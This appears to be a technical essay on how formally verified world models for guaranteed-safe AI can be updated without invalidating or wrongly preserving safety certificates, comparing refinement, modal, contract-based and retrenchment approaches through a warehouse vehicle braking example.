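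Deadlock in a world model is suspicious, because real warehouses do not run out of events and a model in which nothing more can happen rules out every later accident. Relative deadlock-freeness, the Event-B condition that some new event can occur whenever some old one could, prevents an update from introducing deadlocks. *Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Kolano, Furia and colleagues, 2010) gives a stricter rule. In the sequential version of its method, the new transition can start exactly when the old one could and takes exactly as long, although its effect may be more definite.

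### Possibilities

Suppose the warehouse has an emergency-stop button and the specification requires that a worker can always press it. This means that at every point in every run, at least one continuation includes a press, though no particular run has to include one. In the old model, the event "press" can occur in any state. In the new model, its guard is changed to "false", perhaps because nobody has pressed the button for a year. The change passes the guard-strengthening check and every trace property survives, but a worker can no longer press the button in the new model.

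The requirement that "a worker can always press the button" cannot be expressed as a trace property. If some set P of behaviours captured it, all of the old model's behaviours would be in P. The new model's behaviours would then be in P too, because they are a subset of the old model's, yet the new model does not meet the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, "some run terminates, but not all runs must". Branching-time logics can express such properties because they describe the possible futures of a state, whereas linear-time logics such as LTL describe one run at a time.

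An update can remove only other people's options from the world model, such as a worker's chance to press the button or a supervisor's chance to refuse permission. The system's own option to brake remains, because a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, returns results for every action in every state.

Modal transition systems, which Larsen and Thomsen introduced, repair this by separating what a model allows from what it requires. As *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) defines them, they have two kinds of transition, "may" and "must", and every must transition is also a may transition. Suppose a new state s corresponds to an old state t. Refinement then requires the following:

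- If t has a *must* transition to t′, then s has a *must* transition with the same label to some s′ that corresponds to t′.
- If s has a *may* transition to s′, then t has a *may* transition with the same label to some t′ that corresponds to s′.

As in ordinary simulation, every may transition in the new model needs a match in the old one. Every must transition in the old model also needs a match in the new one. An update can therefore delete an optional transition or make it compulsory, but it cannot delete a compulsory one. *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* calls this a "contractual guarantee" that covers every refinement. If "press" is a must transition in every state, the update that disabled it fails the refinement check. A modeller could also keep hazards in the model by making "obstruct" compulsory, so that no update can delete falling pallets.

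Sometimes the requirement is only that *some* way of stopping remains. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) describes disjunctive modal transition systems, which can express this requirement. In these systems, a must transition lists several options, such as the button, a remote cut-off and a trip wire, and at least one has to be present. A must transition that listed every event would rule out deadlock in that state.

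Modal refinement can cause false alarms. *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems* (2023) notes that it is not complete, so every system that satisfies the new model may also satisfy the old one even though no modal refinement exists between them. A gate would reject such an update needlessly. Engineers also need evidence that each must transition in the model can really happen, such as a test of the button. No proof about models can provide this, and neither can coverage, which means only that whatever really happens is in the model.

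### Secrecy and the refinement paradox

The best-known failure concerns secrets. This version comes from Clarkson and Schneider:

```
Old:  output 0, or output 1, or output the secret bit h
New:  output the secret bit h
```

In the old system, both outputs are possible whatever h is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. The new system does only what the old one could do, but it reveals h every time. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* gives a larger example, in which a system that allows everything is refined into one that copies a privileged user's input to an ordinary user's output. The old system protected the secret because an observer had several possible explanations for what they saw, and refinement removed the ones in which the output was unrelated to the secret.

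People call this the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009), which reproduces it in the B method, suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, since refinement aims to preserve the properties a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. That seems right, but it means a certificate of secrecy may not hold after refinement. The paper also shows that a malicious developer can exploit the way a refinement represents data. When several concrete values stand for one abstract value, the choice among them can carry hidden information. A more detailed world model can be exploited in the same way.

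Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind "hyperproperties". A trace property is a set of acceptable behaviours, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its behaviours. They show that refinement by removing behaviours preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a system is acceptable, so is every system whose behaviours are a subset of its own.

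Some secrecy requirements pass this test, but others do not. Observational determinism requires that any two runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start continue to look the same, and removing runs cannot create a pair that violates this. Generalised noninterference requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, so removing the only such run violates it. Requirements on averages can fail too. If three runs have response times of 0.2, 0.2 and 2 seconds, the mean is 0.8 seconds, and an update that removes the two fast runs raises it to 2.

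Protecting every hyperproperty at once would defeat the purpose of the gate. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) proves that a compiler preserves all of them if and only if the compiled program has the same behaviours as the source. For world models described in the same terms, this requirement would forbid every narrowing update, including those that record an improvement in knowledge.

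Researchers have therefore looked for conditions suited to particular kinds of secrecy. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, derives conditions for secure refinement from Carroll Morgan's idea of a "shadow" and applies them to a flight-radar system. Secrecy is harder to preserve in concurrent programs. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) describes a concurrent stack that refines a simpler one but lets a scheduler leak a secret through the order in which it runs threads. Their stronger relation, strong observational refinement, preserves hyperproperties. But Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, found that when runs can be infinite, the usual step-by-step proof needs an added progress condition to establish this relation. *Generalized Security-Preserving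 Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) reports that another repair, transparent trace refinement, works for systems that must keep users fully isolated but can fail where the policy permits some information to flow.

### Specifications for guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to be able to include hyperproperties, causal counterfactual queries and probabilistic temporal logic. They use "safety" in the broad sense common in AI, not the strict sense of formal methods. The theorem that refinement preserves safety properties therefore does not cover everything they call a safety specification. Probability bounds carry over if they hold for every distribution the old model allows and the new model only removes distributions.

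Counterfactual queries are more troublesome than hyperproperties. On the definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a starting point, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative action would have led to a better one. Suppose the vehicle carries a fragile load and can brake hard or gently. Consider two models, each with two hidden conditions that nobody can observe in advance:

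| Model | Hidden condition | If it brakes hard | If it brakes gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak load | Breaks | Breaks |
| A | Sound load | Survives | Survives |
| B | First packing | Breaks | Survives |
| B | Second packing | Survives | Breaks |

If a run records only the braking and the result, both models allow the same four runs, so each refines the other. In model A, the choice of braking never harms the load, because a load that breaks would have broken anyway. In model B, every breakage is a harm, because the other choice would have avoided it. A certificate of "no harm" for A would be false for B, and even a proof that the two models behave identically would not reveal this. To preserve such a certificate, the gate would have to compare the results of *every* action under each hidden condition, and require each row of the new model to match a row of the old one.

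A refinement proof doesn't depend on any particular specification, so someone has to check which kind of property each certificate concerns. If none of the extra obligations below is practical, the verifier can recheck the specification on the new model.

| Property | Does refinement preserve it? | What restores or secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Every run avoids something bad | Yes | Translation through the abstraction relation |
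| Something good eventually happens | Not by Event-B's basic obligations | No deadlock, no endless new events, and no dependence on new events |
| The model never deadlocks | No | Relative deadlock-freeness, or a disjunctive must transition |
| Something remains possible | No | A must transition, or an enabledness obligation |
| Any two runs agree in some respect | Yes | Translation through the abstraction relation |
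| For any two runs, a suitable third exists | No | Identical behaviours, or conditions specific to the policy |
| An average over all runs stays low | No | A limit on each run |
| No action causes counterfactual harm | Not by comparing runs | Matching results under every alternative action |

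## In which direction must a safe world-model update go?

A refinement proof preserves guarantees because the new model allows nothing that the old one ruled out. But removing behaviours is also how a careless edit makes a model too optimistic. Anyone designing a gate therefore has to decide what a safe update should achieve, and there are at least three reasonable answers:

- Old certificates stand. A policy that was safe under the old model is also safe under the new one.
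- The new model covers reality. Everything that can really happen is among the behaviours it allows.
- Old rejections stand. A policy that was unsafe under the old model does not become acceptable under the new one.

Each answer requires one set of behaviours to lie inside another, and the requirements pull in different directions.

### Three inclusions

For a policy π, let O(π) be the set of behaviours that the old model allows when π is running, N(π) the set that the new model allows, and R(π) the set that can really occur. A specification P is a set of acceptable behaviours, and π is safe under the old model if O(π) ⊆ P. This definition of a specification leaves out secrecy and other requirements that compare behaviours with each other.

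Old certificates remain valid if, for every policy π and every specification P, O(π) ⊆ P implies N(π) ⊆ P. By the preservation argument, this holds if N(π) ⊆ O(π) for every π. That condition is also necessary, because P can be O(π) itself, the strictest specification that π meets under the old model, and the certificate for this P remains valid only if N(π) ⊆ O(π).

Old rejections stand if every policy that fails under the old model also fails under the new one, or equivalently, if N(π) ⊆ P implies O(π) ⊆ P. By the same argument with the models exchanged, this implication holds for every policy π and specification P exactly when O(π) ⊆ N(π) for every π.

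Coverage requires R(π) ⊆ N(π), and comparing the old model O with the new model N cannot prove this. Suppose a program compares them and correctly reports that N covers a certain warehouse. If somebody then spills oil on the floor, the program still has the same inputs and gives the same answer, which may now be false. A comparison can show only that N covers reality if O did, which follows when O(π) ⊆ N(π). A widening update therefore cannot lose coverage that the old model had, but a narrowing update can.

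Software developers also need R ⊆ N ⊆ O, but they ensure R ⊆ N by compiling N, so that the running program does only what N allows. For a world model, R ⊆ N has to be supported by evidence.

If old certificates and old rejections must all remain valid, for every policy and every specification, then N(π) = O(π) for every policy, so the two models are equivalent. The only updates allowed are then changes of description, such as converting distances to feet. A gate that imposed both conditions in full would block every update that recorded something new about the environment.

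An update is easier to justify if it only has to preserve the specifications in use. If the only specification is that the vehicle never hits the obstacle, widening the braking range from 4–6 m/s² to 4–7 m/s² adds behaviours but doesn't change whether any rule about when to brake is safe, because only the weakest braking matters. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) develops a relation of this more limited kind, which carries controllers over only for "lower-closed" specifications. These remain satisfied whenever the outputs get smaller, as a limit on stopping distance does. The relation requires the outputs of the two systems to be in the right order, whereas earlier approximate relations required them to be close. The drawback is that somebody may later add a specification of another kind, such as a limit of 6.5 m/s² on braking to protect the load, which holds under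 the range 4–6 m/s² but not under 4–7 m/s².

### Three updates to the braking range

Under the warehouse vehicle's old braking range of 4 to 6 m/s², the certified rule is to start braking by a gap of 12.5 m. Three possible updates have these effects:

| New range | Kind of update | Gap needed | Is the 12.5 m rule still safe under the new model? | Does an ordinary refinement gate accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
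| 5 to 6 m/s² | Narrowing | 10 m | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 to 6 m/s² | Widening | 20 m | No | No |
| 2.5 to 3.5 m/s² | Incomparable | 20 m | No | No |

The gate accepts only the update that loosens the rule. Once the new model takes effect, the verifier will also certify a controller that waits until the gap is 10 m to brake. If the brakes achieve only 4.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 11.1 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. The old model allowed for this braking rate, so the verifier would have rejected the controller.

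Both updates that the gate refuses raise the required gap to 20 m. If somebody proposed the range 2.5–6 after measuring weak braking on an oily floor, the gate would block a correction that makes the vehicle safer, and the system would need another way to respond.

The braking range of 2.5–3.5 m/s² shows that an update can be cautious in one respect and permissive in another. It makes the collision rule stricter, since any gap that is sufficient under the new model was sufficient under the old one. But suppose a second specification forbids braking harder than 4 m/s² because the vehicle carries glass. Any controller that used the brakes would fail this specification under the old model, whereas every controller meets it under the new one, because braking never exceeds 3.5 m/s². If the real brakes can still reach 6 m/s², a controller that meets the specification under the new model may break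 the glass.

An update can therefore keep old certificates valid and still loosen the constraints on the system. To prevent this loosening, a gate would have to check the opposite inclusion.

### Contracts

Engineers who build systems from separately designed components use a notion of refinement that runs in the opposite direction. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines an assume-guarantee contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A contains the assumptions and G the guarantees. An environment of the contract is one whose behaviours all lie in A. An implementation is a component whose behaviour lies in G whenever it operates in such an environment.

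A verified AI system fits this pattern closely. The policy is the component, the safety specification is G, and the world model supplies the assumptions A. The certificate shows that the policy implements the contract, and coverage is the claim that the real warehouse is one of the contract's environments.

A new contract refines an old one if every environment of the old contract is an environment of the new one, and every implementation of the new contract is an implementation of the old one. With ¬A for the behaviours outside A, this amounts to

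A_old ⊆ A_new  and  G_new ∪ ¬A_new ⊆ G_old ∪ ¬A_old

The sets ¬A appear because a contract requires nothing of a component when the assumptions fail. Adding these sets to the guarantees is called "saturation". Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq to check that one saturated contract has weaker assumptions and stronger guarantees than another exactly when it allows more environments and fewer implementations. A buyer applies the same principle when replacing a sensor that works from 0 to 40 °C with an equally accurate one that works from −20 to 50 °C.

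If G stays the same, the second condition follows from the first, so refining the contract means widening the world model. The range 2.5–6 refines the vehicle's contract, while the range 5–6 relaxes it. Incer and colleagues say that relaxing a contract means refining its assumptions and loosening its guarantees. The instruction "accept only refinements" is therefore ambiguous, because it admits the 10 m rule if applied to the world model alone, but the change to 20 m if applied to the contract that contains the world model.

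When a new contract refines the old one, any system that failed the old contract also fails the new one, but a system that passed the old one may not pass the new one. A vehicle that starts braking at 20 m implements both contracts, whereas one that starts at 12.5 m implements only the old one and loses its certificate. A saturated contract is met whenever its assumptions fail, so a narrow world model makes certification easier. For example, if the contract assumes braking of at least 5 m/s², a vehicle that hits an obstacle while braking at 4.5 m/s² has not broken it.

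Sometimes part of the environment is itself a verified system, as when several vehicles share a warehouse. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, study networks divided into groups of agents, where each group makes assumptions about its neighbours. They prove that the groups' contracts together ensure the overall specification exactly when two conditions hold:

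- Everything that a neighbour's own specification permits lies within what the other groups assume about it.
- There is no ring of groups in which each could break the next one's assumptions.

A proof can establish the coverage required by the condition on neighbours' specifications, but whether the neighbouring vehicles behave as specified remains an empirical question. The ban on rings addresses circular excuses. For example, two vehicles might each promise to stay out of a crossing if the other does. If both drive in, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. Narrowing what a vehicle assumes about its neighbours can create such a ring because, as Kanno and colleagues point out, the neighbours can violate an assumption that is too strong.

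### Separating the agent's choices from the environment's responses

A world model describes the agent's available actions and the environment's responses to them. Removing a response makes the agent's task easier, but removing an action can make it harder, so a relation that keeps controllers usable has to treat the two differently. In *Alternating Refinement Relations*, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues noted that ordinary refinement is unsuitable for comparing components in their surroundings, because one component can achieve refinement by constraining the others, for example by refusing their inputs. They introduced alternating simulation to avoid this.

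The definition is easiest to follow in the two-player version that Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, use. Suppose a new state s corresponds to an old state t. Then:

```
for every action a that the old model allows in t,
there is an action b that the new model allows in s, such that
for every new response s′ to b,
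there is an old response t′ to a that corresponds to s′.
```

The controller's actions in the old model must carry over to the new one, and the environment's responses in the new model must have a match in the old one. *A Simpler Alternative* (Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo, 2022) describes this as the controller being at least as powerful in the new model as in the old, and the environment at most as powerful. Alur and colleagues show that alternating simulation preserves properties of the form "the controller can ensure this whatever the environment does", expressed in the logic ATL.

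If a controller works with the old model, alternating simulation guarantees that *some* controller exists for the new model whose runs all correspond to runs of the old controller on the old model. The old controller itself may not work with the new model. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) gives a small example in which two new states correspond to one old state. The action that reaches the target from one new state fails from the other, so a controller that sees only the old state cannot choose correctly. The new controller may also have to contain a copy of the old model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

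Reissig and colleagues therefore define a stricter relation, the feedback refinement relation. It requires every new state to correspond to at least one old state. Whenever s corresponds to t, two further conditions must hold:

- Every action that the old model allows in t is also allowed by the new model in s.
- If the agent takes such an action and the new model responds with s′, then *every* old state corresponding to s′ is one of the old model's responses to the same action.

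A feedback refinement relation transfers the old controller itself to the new model. A component called a quantizer replaces each new state with a corresponding old state, and the controller then chooses its action as before. Reissig and colleagues prove that every run of this combination on the new model corresponds, step by step, to a run of the old controller on the old model. They also prove that if all the old model's controllers carry over through a given quantizer in this way, the quantizer must be a feedback refinement relation. A gate meant to keep every old controller usable without redesign therefore cannot use a weaker condition.

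Calbert and colleagues show that every feedback refinement relation is also an alternating simulation. If each new state corresponds to exactly one old state, the two relations differ only in that alternating simulation lets the action change.

This difference matters in the earlier example of a clear or blocked zone. The new machine allows "proceed" only from 15 m, whereas the old machine allows it from 12.5 m, and Event-B permits this stronger guard. But if "proceed" is the controller's action, feedback refinement fails at 13 m, where the old controller might choose "proceed" but the new model does not allow it. Lowering the new guard to 12.5 m would not help, because a 2 m step from 13 m leaves 11 m, which counts as blocked, whereas in the old model the zone stays clear after "proceed".

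Alternating simulation can still hold for this action if the vehicle can also wait without changing its distance. Whenever the old controller would have proceeded from a distance below 15 m, the new one waits, and the zone stays clear as the old model predicts. But the vehicle might then wait forever and deliver nothing, which would still satisfy the specifications if they cover only the zone.

A world model returns a result for every action, so the condition on actions holds automatically unless an update changes the list of actions. The condition on responses still applies, and it favours updates that narrow the range of responses. A gate based on feedback refinement accepts only one of the three braking updates, 5–6 m/s², just as ordinary refinement does.

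Reissig and colleagues trace their feedback refinement relation to a principle it shares with contracts, "accepting more inputs and generating fewer outputs". The principle has opposite results for the world model and the AI system. A world model takes actions as inputs and produces responses as outputs, so its replacement may produce fewer responses. The AI system takes those responses as inputs, so its replacement must handle more of them. Feedback refinement treats an update as if somebody had replaced the world with a better-behaved one. This comparison is right for deciding whether an old controller would work in the new model, but it gives no reason to think that the world has changed.

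Specifications need translating as well. Calbert and colleagues require that any new behaviour corresponding to an acceptable old behaviour also be acceptable under the new specification. *CSymPlan* (2026), which applies feedback refinement to robot arms, has a similar requirement. The controller inherits the guarantee if the abstraction is sound and the safe and goal regions are approximated conservatively. For a world model, soundness includes coverage of the real environment. The proof assumes this coverage, but an updated model might lack it.

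A feedback refinement relation in both directions, with each state corresponding to itself, forces the two models to have the same actions and responses, consistent with the earlier result about equivalent models. Alternating simulation in both directions is less restrictive, and means that some controller can achieve a specification in one model exactly when some controller can in the other. Gleizer and colleagues use this equivalence to delete redundant actions and environment moves that would be irrational for an opponent of the controller. In the best case, the resulting model was 50 times smaller. A gate based on this equivalence would allow more updates and would stop an update from making an impossible specification achievable, but an individual controller could still gain or lose its certificate.

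### Obligations and evidence

| Update | What to prove about the two models | What the proof secures | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Every new response matches an old one | Old certificates | Evidence that the removed responses do not really occur |
| Widening | Every old response matches a new one | Old rejections, and any coverage the old model had | A fresh check of every policy in use |
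| Incomparable | Neither of these holds | Neither | Both the evidence and the fresh check |

For a widening update, developers can prove that the old model refines the new one, using the ordinary refinement obligations with the two models swapped. If the update also adds actions, policies that use them have no earlier verdict and need to be checked separately. An incomparable update can be made in two steps. The vehicle's range could first widen from 4–6 to 2.5–6, which requires the 20 m rule, and then narrow to 2.5–3.5. The narrowing step needs evidence only if some specification depends on strong braking being impossible, as the glass specification does.

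A widening update does not always require a new proof, because the policy may have some margin. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) represents a deviation as a set of extra transitions in the environment and computes the largest set that a system can tolerate while meeting its specification. If an update adds only transitions from that set, the policy remains safe. For example, a vehicle that always starts braking at 16 m can tolerate any braking rate down to about 3.1 m/s². It would remain safe if the range widened to 3.5–6 m/s², but not if it widened to 2.5–6 m/s².

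In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) compute such margins for systems with continuous states by looking for the largest disturbance under which the same controller still meets the same specification. Earlier work had found the largest disturbance that preserves an alternating simulation, and with it every specification. Ait Si and colleagues consider four common kinds of specification separately, such as staying in a safe region or reaching a goal, and prove that controllers can tolerate larger disturbances than the earlier work allowed. A gate that requires every specification to be preserved will therefore require new certificates for some controllers that are still safe for their actual task.

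A widened model still needs evidence about the world. People often widen a model because they have seen something it excluded, and the new limit may still be too optimistic. If somebody measures 3.5 m/s² on an oily patch and lowers the limit to exactly 3.5, the next patch may be worse. But the widened model still covers everything the old one did.

A narrowing update removes behaviours from the world model, so its proposers should have to show that those behaviours do not occur, at least where a specification depends on them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. For avoiding collisions, lowering the upper braking figure from 6 to 5.5 needs no evidence, but raising the lower figure from 4 to 5 needs substantial evidence.

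Better predictions are not enough to make an update safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, makes the same point as Zou and adds that errors can persist through updates. A new braking model could have half the average error of the old one and still exclude the rare stops at 4.5 m/s² that matter most.

Tests aimed at the removed behaviours are more useful, but they leave some risk. Suppose engineers perform 3,000 stops at full braking and never measure a deceleration below 5 m/s². If weaker braking had probability p at each stop, independently of the others, the chance of never observing it would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.001, so the tests support, with 95% confidence, the claim that at most about one stop in a thousand is weaker than 5 m/s². A fleet that makes 1,000 such stops a day could still average one weak stop a day. The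 result also applies only if the test conditions resemble future ones, including wet floors, worn brakes and heavy loads. Logs of ordinary driving may contain few stops at full braking.

In the model, however, braking is *never* below 5 m/s², so testing should be backed by a physical reason, such as new brakes with a known minimum force or a floor surface that oil cannot make slippery. The update should also record the conditions on which that reason depends, so that somebody reviews it when the floor or tyres change.

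Monitoring can catch some mistakes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which is mainly a research agenda, proposes learned models whose errors can be measured, so that agents could detect and correct deviations while operating. But in the warehouse, a monitor that measured braking only during emergency stops would detect the problem too late. By the time it measured 4.5 m/s², the vehicle would already be within 10 m of an obstacle and would need 11.1 m to stop.

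Operators can avoid this by keeping the 12.5 m controller, which the refinement proof shows is safe under both models, while they collect braking measurements. A reading of 4.5 m/s² would then refute the new model without causing a collision. They can switch to the 10 m controller once the evidence supports the new model.

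## Can a refinement gate block the correction of a mistaken model?

A refinement gate can block the correction of a mistaken model, and it always does when the mistake is an omission. Suppose that a behaviour r can really occur under some policy π but the old model rules it out, so r is in R(π) but not in O(π). Any new model that covers reality must have r in N(π). A refinement proof would have to show that N(π) ⊆ O(π), which is false because r is not in O(π). The gate therefore rejects every model that covers reality, however good the evidence for it, and every model it accepts still omits r. A series of small updates does not help, because a refinement of a refinement still refines the original.

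If the two models use different terms, the gate checks whether the old model allows the translated behaviour α(r). A new model can therefore pass if it describes in detail something that the old one already allowed in outline.

A refinement gate would put pressure on whoever maintains a world model to leave out facts that make the proof fail, since they can't change the warehouse floor the way a developer can change a program. Something similar happened with the Mondex purse, a smartcard that carries money, which a team at NatWest bank developed in the mid-1990s. The team proved by hand that a concrete model of the purse refined an abstract one, and the purse earned ITSEC E6, a security rating that requires such a proof. *Retrenching the Purse*, by Banach, Jeske and colleagues, lists several facts that the models omitted or distorted because the refinement would otherwise have failed. The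 modelled log of failed transactions is unlimited, though a real purse has room for about five entries. A purse clears its log on receiving a hash code, and the model gives every possible log its own code, though in reality two different logs could share one. Mishandling such details could affect the security properties that the proof was about.

### Four kinds of correction

Suppose the modellers of the warehouse forgot about forklifts, which may drive towards the vehicle at 2 m/s. At the weakest braking of 4 m/s², the vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop. A forklift covers 5 m in that time, so the vehicle needs 17.5 m instead of 12.5 m. The braking model assumed stationary obstacles, so adding forklifts to it fails the refinement check. The cruder model, in which the zone ahead is only clear or blocked, can include forklifts because one entering the zone is another case of "obstruct", and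 the model has no stopping distances to contradict. Its guarantee that the vehicle never proceeds into a blocked zone still holds, but a zone boundary at 12.5 m is now too close. In Event-B, a hazard that is not a case of any event in the old model must refine skip, the event that does nothing, so it passes only if it changes nothing that the old model describes.

A correction to a wrong parameter passes the refinement gate if the true values lie inside the old range, which means the old model was too cautious. A more precise model is harder to correct later. If the modellers had set braking at exactly 5 m/s², for example, no other figure could pass.

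Suppose the old model left out whether the floor is wet, and the new model adds it. Event-B lets a modeller add the variable freely but, as the Rodin Handbook explains, an event that changes a variable kept from the old machine must update it as the old event did. If braking is 5–6 m/s² on dry floors and 4–5 m/s² on wet ones, the update passes because both ranges lie within the old model's range of 4–6 m/s². If wet floors reduce braking to 2.5 m/s², which is outside that range, the update fails.

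A refinement gate can pass a change of notation but block a correction to the model's concepts. Déharbe and colleagues replaced 32-bit integers with pairs of shorter numbers, using two conversion functions that exactly undo each other, and proved in the B method that the result was a refinement. Correcting a conceptual mistake is different because it adds or removes distinctions. Suppose the old model sorts everything on a warehouse floor into people, who move, and objects, which don't, and the warehouse then acquires other robots. If the abstraction relation counts a robot as an object, the proof fails because the new model lets robots move. If it counts a robot as a person, the proof can pass, provided the old model lets people move in every way that robots do. The vehicle then keeps as far from robots as from people, which may be acceptable, but the proof doesn't show whether a robot should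 count as a person.

A failing proof is also hard to fix by adjusting the relation. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, replace an unlimited store of numbers with a list that holds at most ten and ignores further additions. If the relation requires the store and the list to have the same contents, adding an eleventh number breaks the refinement. They then let a full list correspond to any store that contains at least the listed numbers. Adding now works, but removing a number fails, because the list drops to nine entries and must again match the store exactly, while the store may still hold extra numbers.

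### Retrenchment

Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton had proposed retrenchment in 1998 for cases like this one. It keeps the shape of a refinement proof and adds two clauses to each operation. In the notation used for Event-B above, with v for the old state, w for the new one and J for the abstraction relation, the obligation is

J(v, w), within(v, w), New(w, w′) ⊢ ∃v′ · Old(v, v′) ∧ (J(v′, w′) ∨ concedes(v, w, v′, w′))

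New and Old are the steps that the two models allow. The "within" clause limits the situations the proof must cover, and the "concedes" clause describes how the resulting states may fail to correspond. Both clauses can also mention inputs, and "concedes" can mention outputs. Without the two clauses, the formula is ordinary refinement. In the list example, the concession is that a full list reports an overflow while the old store accepts the number.

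Now suppose somebody discovers that the warehouse floor is sometimes wet. Take the single operation "brake to a halt from 10 m/s", and let J require the gap to the obstacle to be the same in both models, with a negative gap standing for a collision. The old model allows braking between 4 and 6 m/s². The new one allows the same on a dry floor, but between 2.5 and 4 on a wet one. Dry stops satisfy J, because the old model allows the same stop. For a wet stop, the proof can choose the old stop at 4 m/s², which uses 12.5 m. The real stop uses at most 20 m, so the following concession is enough:

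the floor is wet, and the new gap is at most 7.5 m shorter than the old one

This is more informative than a failed refinement proof because it locates and bounds the disagreement, and an engineer can see that adding 7.5 m to the old rule repairs it.

Under retrenchment, guarantees no longer carry over to whole runs. A refinement proof can be repeated step after step because each step ends in corresponding states. After a conceded step the states may not correspond, so the obligation doesn't cover the steps that follow. The comparison can restart from a state of the old model with the right gap, but the separate stretches may not form a single run of that model. Banach and colleagues call this a "punctured" simulation. The vehicle's old certificate therefore holds only until the first conceded stop. *Retrenching the Purse* states that retrenchment applies much more widely than refinement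 but forfeits refinement's guarantees of correctness.

Concessions also grow as updates accumulate. In *Composition Mechanisms for Retrenchment*, Banach, Jeske and Poppleton show that two successive retrenchments compose into a single one, whose concession covers three cases, in which only the earlier update made an exception, only the later one did, or both did. By the same reasoning, n updates give up to 2ⁿ − 1 cases, or 1,023 after ten updates. Many of these cases would be impossible in practice, but someone has to show that they are impossible.

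A gate that required a retrenchment proof instead of a refinement proof would stop almost nothing. If the "within" clause is false, there is nothing to prove, and Banach and colleagues show how to construct a default retrenchment between practically any two systems. A new operation with no old counterpart needs no proof, so a modeller could add forklifts as a new operation without any check. Banach and colleagues insist that people who know the application must judge every retrenchment. Déharbe and colleagues suggest that the method may be too permissive, and they noted in 2009 that commercial tools for the B method did not support it.

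It is better used as a precise change record. Reviewers of a proposed model would see where it departs from the old one and by how much, and a machine would have checked that the list of departures is complete for the operations and situations it covers. This would be considerably more useful to reviewers than a list of edited lines.

### Relative correctness

Bug fixes raise the same difficulty in ordinary programming. *Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) develops a program that counts the letters, digits and other symbols in a text. The earliest working version recognises only capital letters, and later versions add lower-case letters, digits and everything else. Each later version is plainly better than the one before but does not refine it. Given "abc", the version for capitals counts no letters and the next counts three, which the earlier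 program could never have produced from that input.

They instead use relative correctness. For a given specification, a program's competence domain is the set of starting states from which it gives an acceptable result. One deterministic program is more correct than another, with respect to that specification, if its competence domain contains or equals the other's. The more correct program is then at least as reliable, however often each starting state comes up. Each counting program is more correct, in this sense, than the one before it. One program refines another if and only if it is more correct with respect to *every* specification. Refinement therefore protects even a user who relied on the bug, such as someone who was using the early version to count capitals.

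For a world model, the real environment takes the place of the specification. The definition needs adapting, because a program with several possible results may need only one of them to be acceptable, whereas a world model has to include every response that can really occur. A reasonable version is that the new model must not lose any real behaviour that the old one covered:

R(π) ∩ O(π) ⊆ N(π)

Every model that covers reality meets this condition, so the condition never blocks a correct successor. The update for wet floors passes if wet floors do limit braking to 4 m/s². Raising the lower braking figure from 4 to 5 m/s² fails if the brakes sometimes achieve only 4.5 m/s², although a refinement gate would accept the change.

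The condition depends on R, so a proof about the two models alone can't establish it. Engineers can test it by replaying recorded behaviour and rejecting the new model if it excludes any that the old one allowed. A single logged stop at 4.5 m/s² would be enough to reject the careless edit. The test can't detect the loss of unrecorded behaviours, and a model that allows everything passes it. It works best as an additional check on updates that remove behaviours.

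### Widening before narrowing

A gate that accepts corrections has to let in new behaviours without letting old ones disappear unexamined. Any update can be split so that these changes happen separately. Let U be the model that allows everything either the old or the new one allows:

U(π) = O(π) ∪ N(π)

Going from O to U is a widening and going from U to N is a narrowing, whatever the relation between O and N. This gives a procedure:

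1. Put U into force. Check every policy in use against it, and suspend the certificates of those that fail.
2. Collect evidence that the behaviours in U but not in N do not really occur, at least where a specification depends on them.
3. When reviewers accept the evidence and the verifier accepts the proof that N refines U, put N into force. Every certificate that holds for U carries over.

If the evidence never arrives, the system keeps using U. If the update only adds behaviours, U and N are the same model and the procedure ends after the first step.

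For specifications that apply to each run separately, a policy is safe under U exactly when it is safe under both O and N, because O ∪ N lies inside the set of acceptable behaviours exactly when O and N each do. A policy with a valid certificate for the old model therefore needs only a certificate for the new one. Sometimes the old proof can be repaired along with the model. Between the two changes, a policy must be safe whichever model is right.

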